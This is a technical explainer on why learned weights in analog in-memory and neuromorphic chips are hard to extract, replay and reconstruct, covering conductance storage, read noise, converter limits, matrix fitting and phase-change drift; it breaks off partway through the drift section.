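# Why the learned state of analog and in-memory neuromorphic chips is hard to read and reproduce

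## How an analog chip stores what a network has learned

An analog in-memory computing chip uses electric currents to do the arithmetic of a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are the numbers that set how strongly each input counts. The chip stores these weights as physical quantities, in most designs as the conductances of millions of tiny devices. Conductance measures how easily a device passes current. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate some features of nerve cells, often work the same way, and many also represent the momentary state of each artificial neuron as a voltage.

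Engineers build such chips mainly to save energy. A conventional computer has to move the weights from memory to the processor every time the network uses them, and this takes most of the time and energy (Mehonic and Joksas, *Emerging Nonvolatile Memories for Machine Learning*, 2023). An analog chip instead does the multiplication in the same memory that stores the weights.

Storing weights as conductances makes it harder to read them off the chip, rerun a recorded episode, or find out after an incident why the chip acted as it did. Conductances change over time, differ between devices of the same design, and take on partly random values when written. They can also be read only through a limited number of converters. As a result, some of the information is permanently lost, while the rest remains on the chip but takes effort to recover.

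### From a file to a grid of devices

A digital computer stores a trained network as a file in which each weight is a short string of bits. The voltage in the memory cell behind each bit varies slightly, but the circuit reads anything above a threshold as 1 and anything below it as 0, so each reading removes small disturbances. The file can be copied exactly, and anyone can verify a copy by comparing bits. A second machine that performs the same operations in the same order will produce the same outputs.

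An analog weight has no threshold to protect it from small errors. Suppose a device is meant to store the number 4.2 as a conductance of 4.2 millisiemens. If it settles at 4.21, it stores a slightly different weight and contains no record of the intended value.

The usual arrangement of such devices is the crossbar, a grid of row wires and column wires with one device at each crossing. The chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages. By Ohm's law, a device with conductance G under a voltage V passes a current of G times V, which supplies the multiplication. Each column wire collects the currents of all its devices, and by Kirchhoff's current law these simply add up. The current in column j is therefore

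I_j = Σ_i G_ij V_i

where i runs over the rows. This is one element of a vector-matrix product, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's work, and the crossbar delivers all the columns at once.

Conductances cannot be negative, but weights often are, so designers commonly represent each weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices. In one scheme that Mehonic and Joksas describe, the two conductances lie symmetrically around G_avg, the middle of the range that the devices can reach: G+ = G_avg + kw/2 and G− = G_avg − kw/2, where w is the weight and k converts weight into conductance.

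In an example layer with two inputs and two outputs, the devices' conductances range from 10 to 50 microsiemens (µS), with a midpoint of 30 µS, and k is 20 µS per unit of weight.

| Connection | Weight | G+ (µS) | G− (µS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 1.0 | 40 | 20 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | −1.0 | 20 | 40 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | −0.5 | 25 | 35 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 1.5 | 45 | 15 |

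If the inputs are 2 and 1, at 0.1 volt per unit, the rows carry 0.2 V and 0.1 V. For output 1, the positive column carries 40 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.1 = 10 microamperes (µA), and the negative column carries 20 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.1 = 8 µA. The difference is 2 µA. One unit of output corresponds to 0.1 V × 20 µS = 2 µA, so the result is 1, which matches 1.0 × 2 − 1.0 × 1. For output 2, the positive and negative columns carry 9.5 µA and 8.5 µA, so the result is 0.5.

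An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) then turns the current into a number, rounding it to the nearest step. Suppose the steps are 0.5 µA wide, and the first device in the table has settled at 41 µS instead of 40. The current difference for output 1 is now 2.2 µA, but the converter rounds this to 2.0 µA, so the output is still correct. If both inputs are doubled, the difference is 4.4 µA, which the converter rounds to 4.5 µA, and the output is 2.25 instead of 2. So whether a weight error shows up in the output depends on the input. The effective weight, meaning the weight that best explains what this chip computes, is 1.05, while the intended weight is 1.0. Another pair of devices, at 45 and 24 µS, would also give 1.05, and measuring only the difference could not distinguish the two pairs.

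*RACE-AIMC* (2026), a paper on deciding when to trust an analog chip with a given input, lists further sources of error in real arrays: write precision, read-out noise, converter resolution and imperfections in the surrounding circuits. The wires also have some resistance, so a device's contribution depends slightly on its position in the grid.

Chips also have far fewer converters than devices. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes IBM's HERMES research chip, which has 64 crossbars of 256 by 256 weights, or about 4.2 million in all. Each weight takes four devices, and each line of 256 weights has one converter, so in normal operation each output number depends on 1,024 devices. The ratio is higher in a commercial design, Mythic's Vanguard processor. The company's *Analog Era, Scaled Up* gives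 30 million computing cells and 4,096 converters for the processor's analog half, or roughly 7,300 cells per converter.

### The devices

Phase-change memory (PCM), the technology in the HERMES chip, stores a value in a small piece of material that conducts electricity well when crystalline and poorly when glassy. Heat from electrical pulses converts part of the material from one form to the other, and the proportion of each sets the conductance. IBM Research describes the possible values as a continuum between the two states. The conductance drifts after the value is written.

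ReRAM (or RRAM) consists of a thin insulating layer, usually a metal oxide, between two metal electrodes. In the common filamentary type, a voltage pulse forms a conducting path through the layer, and later pulses thicken or partly dissolve it. The shape of the path sets the conductance, and identical pulses can change the conductance by different amounts. ReRAM and phase-change devices count as memristors, two-terminal devices whose conductance depends on the pulses they have received.

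Floating-gate cells, the basis of flash memory, are transistors with an extra gate surrounded by insulation. Charge trapped on this gate changes how easily the transistor conducts. Flash needs about 10 volts to write, compared with less than 3 for the two memristor types, and it writes far more slowly. But it is a mature technology, and the comparison in Mehonic and Joksas lists no drift for it. Microchip specifies up to 8 bits per cell, ten years of retention at operating temperature and 100,000 write cycles for its own product in *Mythic® Selects memBrain™ Technology from Silicon Storage Technology® for its Next Generation* (2026).

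Some chips compute in analog but store their weights digitally. BrainScaleS-2, a neuromorphic chip from Heidelberg University, has 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapse circuits (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025, *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*). Each synapse circuit has a small digital memory beside it that holds a 6-bit weight, and anyone with access can copy these bits exactly. The synapse then produces an analog current pulse whose strength depends on the weight, and the neuron collects the charge on a capacitor.

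### What belongs to the learned state besides the weights

The learned state of a chip is everything on it that training or experience has set and that affects its behaviour. On BrainScaleS-2, this includes more than the weights. Small manufacturing differences make two of its synapses deliver different currents for the same 6-bit weight. *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2020) describes calibration routines that compensate by measuring the individual chip and adjusting digital settings until synaptic currents have similar strength across neurons and input pulses match in length to within 0.3 nanoseconds. A copy of the weights without these settings omits part of what determines their effect. *On the Non-Associativity of Analog Computations* (2023) reports that individual chips still behave differently after calibration.

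HERMES also stores calibration settings that correct the offset and gain of each converter. Engineers determine them once, and they stay the same whichever network the chip runs. They are still part of the learned state because they come from measurements on that one chip and changing them changes its outputs.

Other parts of the state last only a moment. On BrainScaleS-2, each neuron's membrane potential is a voltage on a capacitor, and both this voltage and the currents flowing into the neuron change continuously. The circuits run about a thousand times faster than the biological processes they imitate. In the training experiments of *Event-based Backpropagation for Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2023), the chip spent 38 microseconds on each example. Each synapse circuit also measures how closely incoming and outgoing pulses coincide in time, which the chip's learning rules can use. Anyone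 who wants to know these quantities at a given instant has to record them then.

The rest of the stored state is in the chip's digital circuits. Taner Ozcelik, chief executive of the chip company Mythic, told Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, that the firm's analog part is "a matrix multiplier at the moment", which covers 95% of the problem and leaves 5% to other circuits. In HERMES, digital units scale each output, apply the network's nonlinear functions and, for networks with memory, keep the running memory values in registers. The digital state is stored as ordinary bits, which can be copied exactly wherever the chip offers a way to read them out.

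### Where the weights came from

Two chips with identical crossbars can pose very different problems to someone examining them, depending on how the weights got there.

Many chips receive their weights from a stored digital file. Mythic's *M1076 Analog Matrix Processor* describes this workflow for the company's flash-based processor. A developer trains a model in standard software, converts its weights to 8-bit integers, retrains it to suit the analog circuits, and programs the result into the chip. HERMES also starts from a file. Its engineers translate each weight into a target conductance, then use a procedure called program-and-verify, in which they apply a pulse, read the device, and repeat until the reading is close enough to the target. The chip then holds an approximate physical copy of the file, which still exists elsewhere.

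When a network is trained with the hardware in the loop, the chip's behavior affects the weights it ends up with. In *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing* (2020), the BrainScaleS-2 chip ran the network on each batch of examples, while software used the recorded activity to calculate new weights and write them to the chip. Because the chip's irregularities influenced every round, the training could compensate for them. There is still a file of the final weights, but it suits the chip used in training. In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) use the term "mortal computation" for a learned solution tied to its hardware in this way.

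A chip may also keep learning in use, so that its weights depend on the inputs it has received since delivery. *Structural plasticity on an accelerated analog neuromorphic hardware system* (2019) describes another mode of operation in which BrainScaleS-2 can do this. The on-chip processor reads the synapses' timing measurements and rewrites weights while the network runs. The weights remain digital, so someone studying the chip could at least save them at intervals.

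Training a network directly on memristors leaves less of a record of its weights to save. In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) trained ReRAM arrays of up to 8,064 devices with single pulses of less than one volt. Each pulse lowered one device's conductance by a small and partly random amount. No circuit checked the result against a target, because the method needs only the direction of the change to be right. Software still calculated the gradients in their single-layer experiment, so the device was not yet self-sufficient, but the experiment shows how a network can come to work well without anyone specifying the values of its weights.

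### What is on sale and what is in the laboratory

The analog chips that companies sell or are preparing to sell run networks trained beforehand. Mythic says its M1, which holds up to 80 million weights, is "in customers' hands today". This is the clearest claim of commercial use for a chip with analog weights, though it is the company's own account.

Other companies are less far along. EnCharge, which grew out of Princeton research, announced its EN100 chip in May 2025. The chip computes with switched capacitors, whose behaviour depends on their geometry. By November 2026 the company had announced no shipments or price, and *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) treats the product as not yet in volume production. TetraMem uses ReRAM. *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that the company had made its MLX200 chip and run first tests,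 with evaluation samples expected in the second half of 2026. In late October, *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reported that the chip's successor, the MLX300, had just reached tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. The MLX300 is designed to hold 64 million 4-bit weights.

The focus on finished networks has an economic reason. Ulmann and colleagues point out that a developer trains a network rarely but runs it for every query, and that at scale, running it can account for more than 90% of the total energy and cost.

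HERMES and BrainScaleS-2 are research machines. *Sustainable operation of research infrastructure for novel computing* (2025) documents how the Heidelberg group turned BrainScaleS-2 from a laboratory setup into a shared research platform. Learning on memristors is at an earlier stage. *M2RU* (2025), which presents a memristor design for continual learning, reports that no memristor version of a gated recurrent network, a common type of network with memory, yet supported such learning on the chip. The products from Mythic, EnCharge and TetraMem are all for running trained models, so the evidence on analog chips that learn in use comes from laboratories.

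### Extraction, replay and reconstruction

Weight extraction means obtaining a network's weights from the chip that holds them. For a chip with a digital master copy, full extraction would recover the exact integers in the file. This can work despite analog errors if each error is smaller than half the distance between neighbouring levels. For evenly spaced levels, that limit is about 3% of the full range with 4-bit weights and about 0.2% with 8-bit weights. A memristor array that learned through unchecked pulses has no such integers to recover, so extraction can only find effective weights that make a model behave as the chip does, within some stated error. Le Gallo and colleagues calculated such weights for HERMES in order to measure accuracy. They sent 2,048 random inputs to each crossbar and computed the matrix that best fitted the outputs.

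Deterministic replay means running a system again from its recorded state and inputs, with every step coming out the same. The strict test requires every number leaving the converters to be identical. To pass it, an engineer needs the starting state, including short-lived voltages, and the inputs with their timing. The engineer must also deal with read noise, the random change in a device's measured conductance from one reading to the next. Lasting errors are less of an obstacle when the replay runs on the same chip because, as *RACE-AIMC* notes, real chips do not re-randomise themselves between runs. A looser test requires only the same decision, such as the same label for an image, or the same spread of results over many runs. Mythic advertises "deterministic execution", but it explains the phrase as predictable performance and power rather than identical outputs.

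Forensic reconstruction means working out afterwards what state a system was in and why it acted as it did. If a camera with an analog chip failed to detect a pedestrian, an investigator would want to know whether the network as delivered would have made the same mistake, or whether the chip had changed since. The chip's behaviour may be enough to settle this, without the exact value of any weight. Even a perfect reading of all the weights may not be enough, because it describes the chip as it was after the accident. If a master copy exists, the investigator can start from that file and estimate how writing errors and ageing had changed the weights by the day of the accident. If the chip has been learning in use and nobody saved its state, the investigator has to start from the chip as it is now and estimate what its earlier state was.

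## Measuring a single weight and a whole array

An owner or auditor with proper access to an analog chip can measure its weights in two ways. They can switch on one cell at a time and convert its current into a number, or they can send known inputs through the whole array and calculate which weights best fit the outputs. In both cases, the signal picks up errors as it travels from the device through wires and amplifiers to a converter.

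### From the device to a number

To read a cell, the chip applies a voltage too low to change the stored value, often 0.1 or 0.2 V, and measures the current. At 0.2 V, a phase-change cell with a conductance of 5 µS passes only 1 µA. In *Gradient descent-based programming of analog in-memory computing cores* (2023), Büchel, Vasilopoulos and colleagues report currents below 1 µA for single devices. Measuring such small currents accurately takes a very precise circuit and a long reading, and they judge that the converters built into a computing array usually cannot do it. On the HERMES chip, Le Gallo and colleagues read single cells with a 512-nanosecond pulse each, after 256 nanoseconds of preparation.

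Part of the noise in the current is thermal, meaning that it comes from the random motion of electrons in any conductor. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a design study, gives its variance as

σ_I² = 4 k_B T G Δf

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, G the conductance and Δf the range of frequencies that the reading circuit lets through. With the study's values of 0.2 V and 50 MHz, a 10 µS device at room temperature has thermal noise of about 3 nanoamperes on a current of 2 µA, or 0.14%. If that were all, one quick reading could tell more than a hundred levels apart, even with six standard deviations between neighbours.

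The conductance itself also fluctuates. Luquin, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing*, recorded the current through phase-change devices at 0.2 V and found mostly 1/f (flicker) noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. Devices with higher conductance fluctuated more in absolute terms, but the relative errors were largest in weakly conducting devices.

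In oxide ReRAM, the current often jumps between a few levels as defects near the conducting path capture and release electrons, an effect called random telegraph noise. *Compact and Energy-Efficient Memristive Spiking Neuromorphic Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Tasks* (2026) models the relative size of this noise as a power of the conductance, following earlier measurements on hafnium oxide. *Benchmarking stochasticity behind reproducibility* (2024) maps the noise of 148 conductance states in nine tantalum-oxide devices. Its reference is a spacing of 2 µS between levels, and a state meets it if the standard deviation of its noise is below an eighth of that spacing, or 0.25 µS. The study shows examples of both quiet and noisy states, so a precision figure for one state of one device may not hold for another.

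The device also receives less than the nominal voltage. The wires use up some of the voltage, a loss called IR drop (current I times resistance R). The transistor that selects the cell uses up a little more, and this loss grows with the cell's conductance. The cell therefore seems to conduct slightly less than it does, and Luquin and colleagues call the result its "apparent weight". In their simulations, the amplifier that should hold the column at a fixed voltage also lets it shift by a few millivolts when the column draws current.

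Unlike noise, these losses are the same whenever the weights and inputs are the same, so a good enough model of the circuit can calculate them. But the loss at one cell depends on which other cells are conducting. Crosstalk has a similar effect, because neighbouring lines act as the two plates of a small capacitor, and a pulse on one line shifts the voltage on the next. For both reasons, a cell can give a different result when it is read alone than when it is read with other cells.

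At the end of the chain the converter rounds the signal, and its steps are coarse for a single cell, because its range has to cover the current of a whole column. If a column has n cells and an N-bit converter just covers their combined maximum, a single cell gets only

N_eff = N − log₂ n

bits. Antolini, Lico and colleagues (2026), in *High-Precision Close-to-Analog Programming of PCM Cells as Devices for AiMC Edge-AI*, derive this formula and show its effect on a phase-change chip from STMicroelectronics. The chip's converters deliver 11 bits, one of which is the sign. A single cell reaches at most about 1/128 of the range, which costs seven of the other ten bits and leaves three, enough for eight levels.

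On HERMES, the highest conductance that Le Gallo and colleagues programmed into a single device gave 80 counts on a 12-bit converter, which can count to 4,095. Digital circuits then rescale the results and reduce them to 8 bits before passing them on, so an auditor would want the original counts.

### What averaging can remove

One way to reduce the error in a reading is to repeat it and take the mean. If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², the mean of N readings has variance σ²/N and standard deviation σ/√N. A hundred readings therefore cut the error to a tenth, and ten thousand cut it to a hundredth. Engineers call noise that is independent from one reading to the next white. *NOVA-CIM* (2026) derives the same rule for a design that reads each current as a stream of random bits, assuming that the noise is independent from one cycle to the next.

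Averaging repeated readings can resolve differences smaller than the converter's step size, provided there is enough noise. Suppose the true value is 3.3 steps. Without noise, the converter returns 3 every time, so the mean is also 3. With noise of about half a step, some readings are 4 or 2, and the mean of many readings is close to 3.3. Antolini and colleagues put the minimum noise at a standard deviation of 1/√12 of a step, or about 0.29. To check their chip, they read 1,600 cells 1,200 times each, and in every cell the readings spread over more than one step.

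The square-root rule fails for 1/f noise because successive errors are correlated. If the noise power at frequency f is A/f, the variance between two frequencies f₁ and f₂ is A ln(f₂/f₁), so every tenfold range of frequencies contributes the same amount. Averaging over a time T removes most of the fluctuations at frequencies above about 1/T and leaves the slower ones.

Suppose a chip takes one reading per microsecond, and a device's fluctuations range from a million per second down to about one per day, a span of 11 factors of ten. Averaging 10,000 readings takes 10 milliseconds and removes the fluctuations in roughly the fastest four of the 11, so the standard deviation falls to √(7/11), or 80%, of its original value. With white noise, the same averaging would reduce the standard deviation to 1%.

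Vernotte and Lantz (2014), in *Metrology and 1/f noise*, write that 1/f noise "does not decrease by averaging but remains almost the same". They show that measurement is still possible at this "flicker floor", but the usual confidence intervals no longer apply. The correct intervals depend on the number of readings, their scatter, and an assumption about the slowest fluctuation. An auditor who divides the scatter of phase-change readings by √N will therefore claim too much precision.

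How much this matters depends on whether the auditor wants to know the conductance during the measurement or later. The slow part of the noise is a real change in the device, so a 10-millisecond average can measure the conductance well over those 10 milliseconds but predict it less well an hour later. *Predicting the variance of a measurement with 1/f noise* (2013) treats the similar case of calibrating an instrument and using it later, where the variance depends on the length of the calibration, the length of the measurement and the time between them. In phase-change memory, the conductance also drifts in one direction as it fluctuates.

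*Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* proposes correlated double sampling, in which the circuit takes two samples in quick succession and subtracts one from the other to cancel slow errors common to both. This works well for slow errors in an amplifier, which are present whether or not the cell is conducting. It is less clear that it would work for errors in the device itself, because a fluctuating conductance disturbs the current only while current flows. A reference sample taken with the cell switched off therefore does not contain the error that the circuit needs to subtract.

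### Two errors behind one number of bits

Published precision figures often mix the error in setting a weight with the uncertainty in reading it. Suppose a device should hold 40 µS but has settled at 41 µS, and repeated readings give 41.0 ± 0.1 µS. The setting error is 1 µS, and the reading uncertainty is 0.1 µS.

The 1 µS writing error matters to a designer who wants the chip to behave like the software model. Only the 0.1 µS reading error limits someone extracting the weights the chip actually uses, because a badly written weight can still be read accurately. The writing error matters to them only if they want to recover the exact integers in a digital master copy from the chip.

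The two errors are related because program-and-verify uses readings to decide when to stop, so it cannot reliably write a weight more precisely than the circuit can read one. If an independent measurement confirms that a device is very close to its target, its readings must be at least that good. But a device may be far from its target because of coarse writing pulses, a generous stopping margin or later change in the device, none of which makes its present value harder to read.

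### Fitting the whole array at once

Suppose a column has two cells. It carries 4.1 µA with 0.1 V on the first row alone, 1.9 µA with 0.1 V on the second row alone, and 5.7 µA with 0.1 V on both. Reading cell by cell gives conductances of 41 and 19 µS, which predict 6.0 µA with both rows on, 0.3 µA more than measured. Least squares instead finds the conductances that minimise the sum of the squared errors over all three measurements. These are 40 and 18 µS, with an error of 0.1 µA in each measurement.

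The mismatch could be noise or an interaction between the cells. Repeating the measurements would help tell which, because an interaction would produce the same mismatch each time.

For a full array, an engineer applies many input vectors x, records the output vectors y, and looks for the matrix Ŵ that minimises the sum of ‖y − Ŵx‖². If the columns of X are the inputs and the columns of Y the outputs, the solution is

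Ŵ = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ)⁻¹

Working out all of an array's weights from its outputs requires at least as many input vectors as the array has rows, and the inputs have to vary independently. If one row is off in every test, the outputs contain no information about its weights.

Fitting also measures weights more precisely than reading single cells does with the same number of operations. Suppose an array has 256 rows and every output has noise of standard deviation σ, whatever the input. With 2,048 operations, an engineer can switch on each row by itself eight times at full strength, which leaves an error of σ/√8, or about 0.35σ, in each weight. If the operations instead use random inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, where 1 is full strength, each one carries information about all 256 rows, and the error in each fitted weight is only about 0.04σ. The advantage shrinks if much of the noise comes from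 the devices, because the noise then increases with the number of active cells.

Le Gallo and colleagues fitted a matrix Ŵ to each HERMES crossbar in this way, using 2,048 random inputs. Because they had programmed a known random matrix W beforehand, they could split the total error, the difference between the chip's output and the exact product Wx, into two parts:

- the linear error, Ŵx − Wx, which comes from differences between the fitted and intended weights;
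- the residual error, y − Ŵx, which no choice of weights can explain.

The residual error includes momentary read noise, leakage, voltage loss along the wires, and nonlinearity in the converters and input pulses. The linear error only approximately measures programming errors, because the fit also includes any loss roughly proportional to the weight.

When the team stored each weight in a single device, nearly all of the error was linear. When they used up to two devices per weight, the linear error fell and the residual error became noticeable. They attributed this to more leakage and to higher currents, which reach the less linear part of the converter's range.

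Overall, HERMES matched the precision of a digital processor with about 3 bits per weight when it used one device per weight, and between 3 and 4 bits when it used two. These figures come from the total error, most of which is the difference between the chip's weights and the intended ones. The fitted matrix predicts the chip's outputs considerably better than the intended matrix does, so an auditor who fits the weights can know them to more than 3 or 4 bits of precision.

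### Programming without precise single-cell readings

Büchel and colleagues applied the same idea to writing. Their method starts from roughly programmed devices and sends batches of random inputs through the array, whereas program-and-verify checks devices one at a time. A computer compares the outputs with the correct products, calculates how each weight contributed to the error (the gradient), and sets the next programming pulses accordingly. The chip never has to read any individual cell accurately. The method also keeps correcting every cell until the end, while program-and-verify stops adjusting a cell once it reaches its target, even if the cell then drifts while the circuit programs others.

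On two phase-change crossbars, the new method raised the accuracy of a small image-recognition network from 84.75% to 86.01%. With two devices per polarity and 500 rounds of correction, the programming error practically vanished, leaving only the error that no choice of weights could explain. The method also worked on a second type of device, whose conductance was too low for the converters to resolve single cells. Program-and-verify produced large errors on those devices.

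The most useful result for extraction comes from Büchel and colleagues, who measured the same array both by reading its cells one by one and by fitting a matrix to its outputs. Ordinary programming left the single-cell readings closer to target than the researchers' new method did, but it left the fitted weights further away and made the multiplication less accurate. Someone relying only on single-cell readings would therefore have judged the worse programming to be the better. Büchel and colleagues explain that their method deliberately moves individual readings off target to compensate for small nonlinearities in the circuit.

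IBM Research's *The future of analog AI hardware* argues that what matters in practice is whether the multiplication for a whole layer is right, and that a single cell can change between one measurement and the next. A chip that no longer needs accurate single-cell readings for programming may not have the circuits to take them, in which case an auditor would have to rely on fitting.

### Different weights for the same cell

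Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks*, tested how much the result depends on the choice of inputs. Their chip has two 16-by-16 arrays of floating-gate cells, which they used for the two layers of a small network that recognises handwritten digits in 4-by-4-pixel images. Each input is a pulse whose length represents its value. While the pulse lasts, the cell passes a current proportional to its weight, and an amplifier at the end of each column adds up the charge.

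The cells work in a range where the current depends exponentially on the gate voltage, so small disturbances have large effects. One comes from the amplifiers, which let the column voltage sag as the current rises. The median amplifier supplied 14 µA per volt of sag, so a column current of 140 nA would lower the voltage by 10 mV.

The other disturbance is crosstalk. To measure it, the team switched on input lines in pairs and compared the result with the sum of the two weights measured separately. The differences were largest for lines next to each other on the chip and smallest for pairs with another line in between. Some consecutively numbered lines are further apart than others, and the differences followed the physical layout rather than the numbering.

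They then extracted the weights in four ways:

1. They switched on one input line at a time and varied the length of its pulse.
2. They switched on all lines except one and found the missing line's contribution by subtraction.
3. They applied 512 random input vectors and fitted the weights.
4. They applied 512 of the small digit images and fitted the weights.

The methods gave different weights for the same cells. Turning on a single line causes no crosstalk from active neighbours and little voltage sag, so the measurement leaves out losses that occur in normal use. Both effects are close to their strongest when all lines but one are on, and are in between for random inputs and images.

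Filippeschi and colleagues compared the sets of weights by using each one to predict the chip's outputs for a new batch of 512 digit images. They scored the predictions by signal-to-error ratio, which is the typical size of the predicted output divided by the typical size of the error, after correction for a linear fit. The two sets extracted from random inputs and from images gave the best predictions. The team first assumed an ideal multiplier, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. They then repeated the extraction from the same measurements with a model of the voltage sag, with a model of the crosstalk, and with both.

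| Circuit model used in extraction | Weights from random inputs | Weights from digit images |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal multiplier | 25.6 | 32.6 |
| Voltage sag only | 31.2 | 36 |
| Crosstalk only | 33.7 | 58.6 |
| Both | 42.6 | 67.1 |

A ratio of 25.6 corresponds to an error of about 3.9% of the signal, and a ratio of 67.1 to about 1.5%. Modelling the circuit therefore cut the error by about half for weights from images and by 40% for weights from random inputs, without new measurements. Crosstalk mattered more than voltage sag here, but Filippeschi and colleagues warn that this could change with other inputs or a larger array.

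They conclude that the idea of a "true" weight becomes "context-dependent", which is correct for the effective weight. If an auditor reports effective weights without the inputs used to find them, nobody can tell when those weights apply. But the charge on a floating gate does not depend on which other lines are active; only the current it lets through does. In principle, one fixed number for each cell and a good model of the circuit would describe the chip in every context, and the gains in the table show that this approach recovers much of the loss.

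The full model does not yet recover everything. With a complete model, random inputs and images should lead to the same weights, which should predict equally well apart from noise. Instead, the weights from images still predicted better, and their lead grew from 27% under the ideal model to 58% under the full one. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the model uses the same strength for all amplifiers, although the measured values differed from column to column, and includes crosstalk only between immediate neighbours. The test also favours weights from images, because it consists of images. An auditor who wants to know how a chip responds to unusual inputs cannot rely on the ratio of 67.1 and would need to test on inputs of that kind.

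Simulations by Luquin and colleagues also support modelling the circuit. Their fast model of a 512-row column includes wire loss, the selecting transistor and the amplifier. It predicted an error of 2.51% relative to ideal multiplication, compared with 2.54% in a full circuit simulation. A simple model can therefore reproduce the known physics, but this comparison doesn't test how well it would match a manufactured chip. When they added read noise from their phase-change measurements, it caused about as much error as the wire loss. No circuit model can predict the error from this noise in an individual reading.

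Anyone who wants to use extracted weights elsewhere may also need the circuit model. In simulations by Filippeschi and colleagues, crosstalk and voltage sag added 1.9% to the classification error of the small digit network, 14.95% to that of a larger one, and 22% to that of a network for colour photographs. Retraining with the circuit model removed nearly all of the added error in the first network and brought the error of the other two below its level without crosstalk and voltage sag. But the retrained weights are fitted to the distorted circuit, so they would probably behave differently in software that assumes ideal multiplication than they do on the chip.

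### Precision in recent work

Better devices can reduce read noise at its source. Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, built phase-change cells with a thin layer of carbon alongside the phase-change material. When part of the material is glassy, much of the read current flows through the carbon, which is more stable. The signal-to-noise ratio was four times that of conventional cells. In a 10-by-8 array, the team measured more than 5 bits of precision for complete multiplications, compared with the 3 to 4 bits they give as typical. Some states exceeded 6 bits, while states close to fully crystalline had larger errors because the carbon layer helps them less.

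These figures compare the chip's output with the ideal result, so they again include the difference between the stored and intended weights. The improvement in read noise is more relevant to extraction.

*Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) models memristors made from a ruthenium compound, using data from 3,000 devices. Read noise alone is at most 80.54 nanosiemens in devices that reach 5.90 millisiemens, or 0.0014% of the maximum conductance. The spacing between 14-bit levels is more than four times the noise. According to the paper, telegraph noise usually limits ReRAM with oxide filaments to 4 to 6 bits.

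The molecular figure excludes errors from wires and converters, which could be considerable. At 0.2 V, a single device at maximum conductance would pass about 1.2 milliamperes, whereas a HERMES converter begins to saturate at about 0.1 milliamperes for a whole line of cells.

Antolini and colleagues improved the reading procedure without changing the device. During programming, they summed repeated readings of each cell before comparing the total with the target. Five readings raised the nominal resolution from 3 bits to 5.3, and 2,400 readings raised it to 14.2. They programmed a layer of a small language model at 7.56 effective bits using 16 readings per check, and an image-recognition network at 10.5 effective bits using 2,400.

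Summing readings clearly helped. After 24 hours, with drift corrected, arrays programmed with five readings per check multiplied 2.5% more accurately than arrays programmed with one, and those programmed with 2,400 readings multiplied 4.8% more accurately. But the 14.2-bit figure is a poor guide to how well anyone could read the weights, because Antolini and colleagues calculate effective bits from the difference between the target and the summed reading that ended the programming. For 14.2 bits, this difference has to be about one count in 19,000.

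Under the paper's condition, each reading needs noise of at least 0.29 of a converter step. If the noise is independent between readings, the sum of 2,400 readings varies by at least 14 counts (0.29 × √2,400) from one series to the next. Programming stops when a sum lands close to the target by chance, and a second series on the same cell would usually land further away. With noise of 14 counts, the conductance is known to 10 or 11 bits at best, and 1/f noise would reduce this further. That is still far better than the 3 bits of a single reading.

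## Conductance drift and the age of a reading

An accurate reading of an analog weight describes the device only at the moment of the reading. Phase-change cells start losing conductance as soon as they are written, and the conductance of ReRAM devices drifts both up and down. To compare a chip with its digital master copy, or to find out which weights it held last month, an investigator has to work back from a later reading. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how regular the drift is and how much the investigator knows about each device's history.

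### Why phase-change cells lose conductance

The chip lowers a phase-change cell's conductance by melting part of its crystalline material with a short pulse. The melt cools so fast that its atoms freeze in a disordered, glassy arrangement. Over time, the atoms settle into more stable positions, and the glass becomes less conductive.

Abou El Kheir and Bernasconi (2026), in *On the origin of in-gap states in amorphous Ge2Sb2Te5*, simulated this process in the standard phase-change material, a compound of germanium, antimony and tellurium. Current through the glass depends mainly on "in-gap states", energy levels that defects create in a range where a perfect material would have none. In 40 small simulated samples, the great majority of these states involved "wrong" bonds, which do not occur in the crystal, such as those between two germanium atoms. The number of in-gap states fell during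 simulated ageing, which would raise the resistance.

Some defects need little energy to rearrange and others need a lot. The average waiting time grows exponentially with the energy required, so if the energies are evenly spread, about as many defects disappear between 10 and 100 seconds as between 10 and 100 days. In models of this kind, the activation energy E_a, the energy that charge needs to move through the glass, grows with the logarithm of time:

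E_a(t) = E_a(t₀) + c ln(t/t₀)

Conductance is proportional to exp(−E_a/k_B T), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. Combining the two gives the drift law

G(t) = G(t₀) (t/t₀)^(−v), with v = c/(k_B T)

where t is the time since writing, t₀ is a reference time shortly after writing, and v is the drift exponent.

With v = 0.05 and t₀ = 20 seconds, a cell has 77% of its initial conductance after an hour, 66% after a day and 49% after a year. It loses 11% of its remaining conductance with every tenfold increase in age, whether from 20 to 200 seconds or from one day to ten. With v = 0.006, it would have 95% of its initial conductance after a day.

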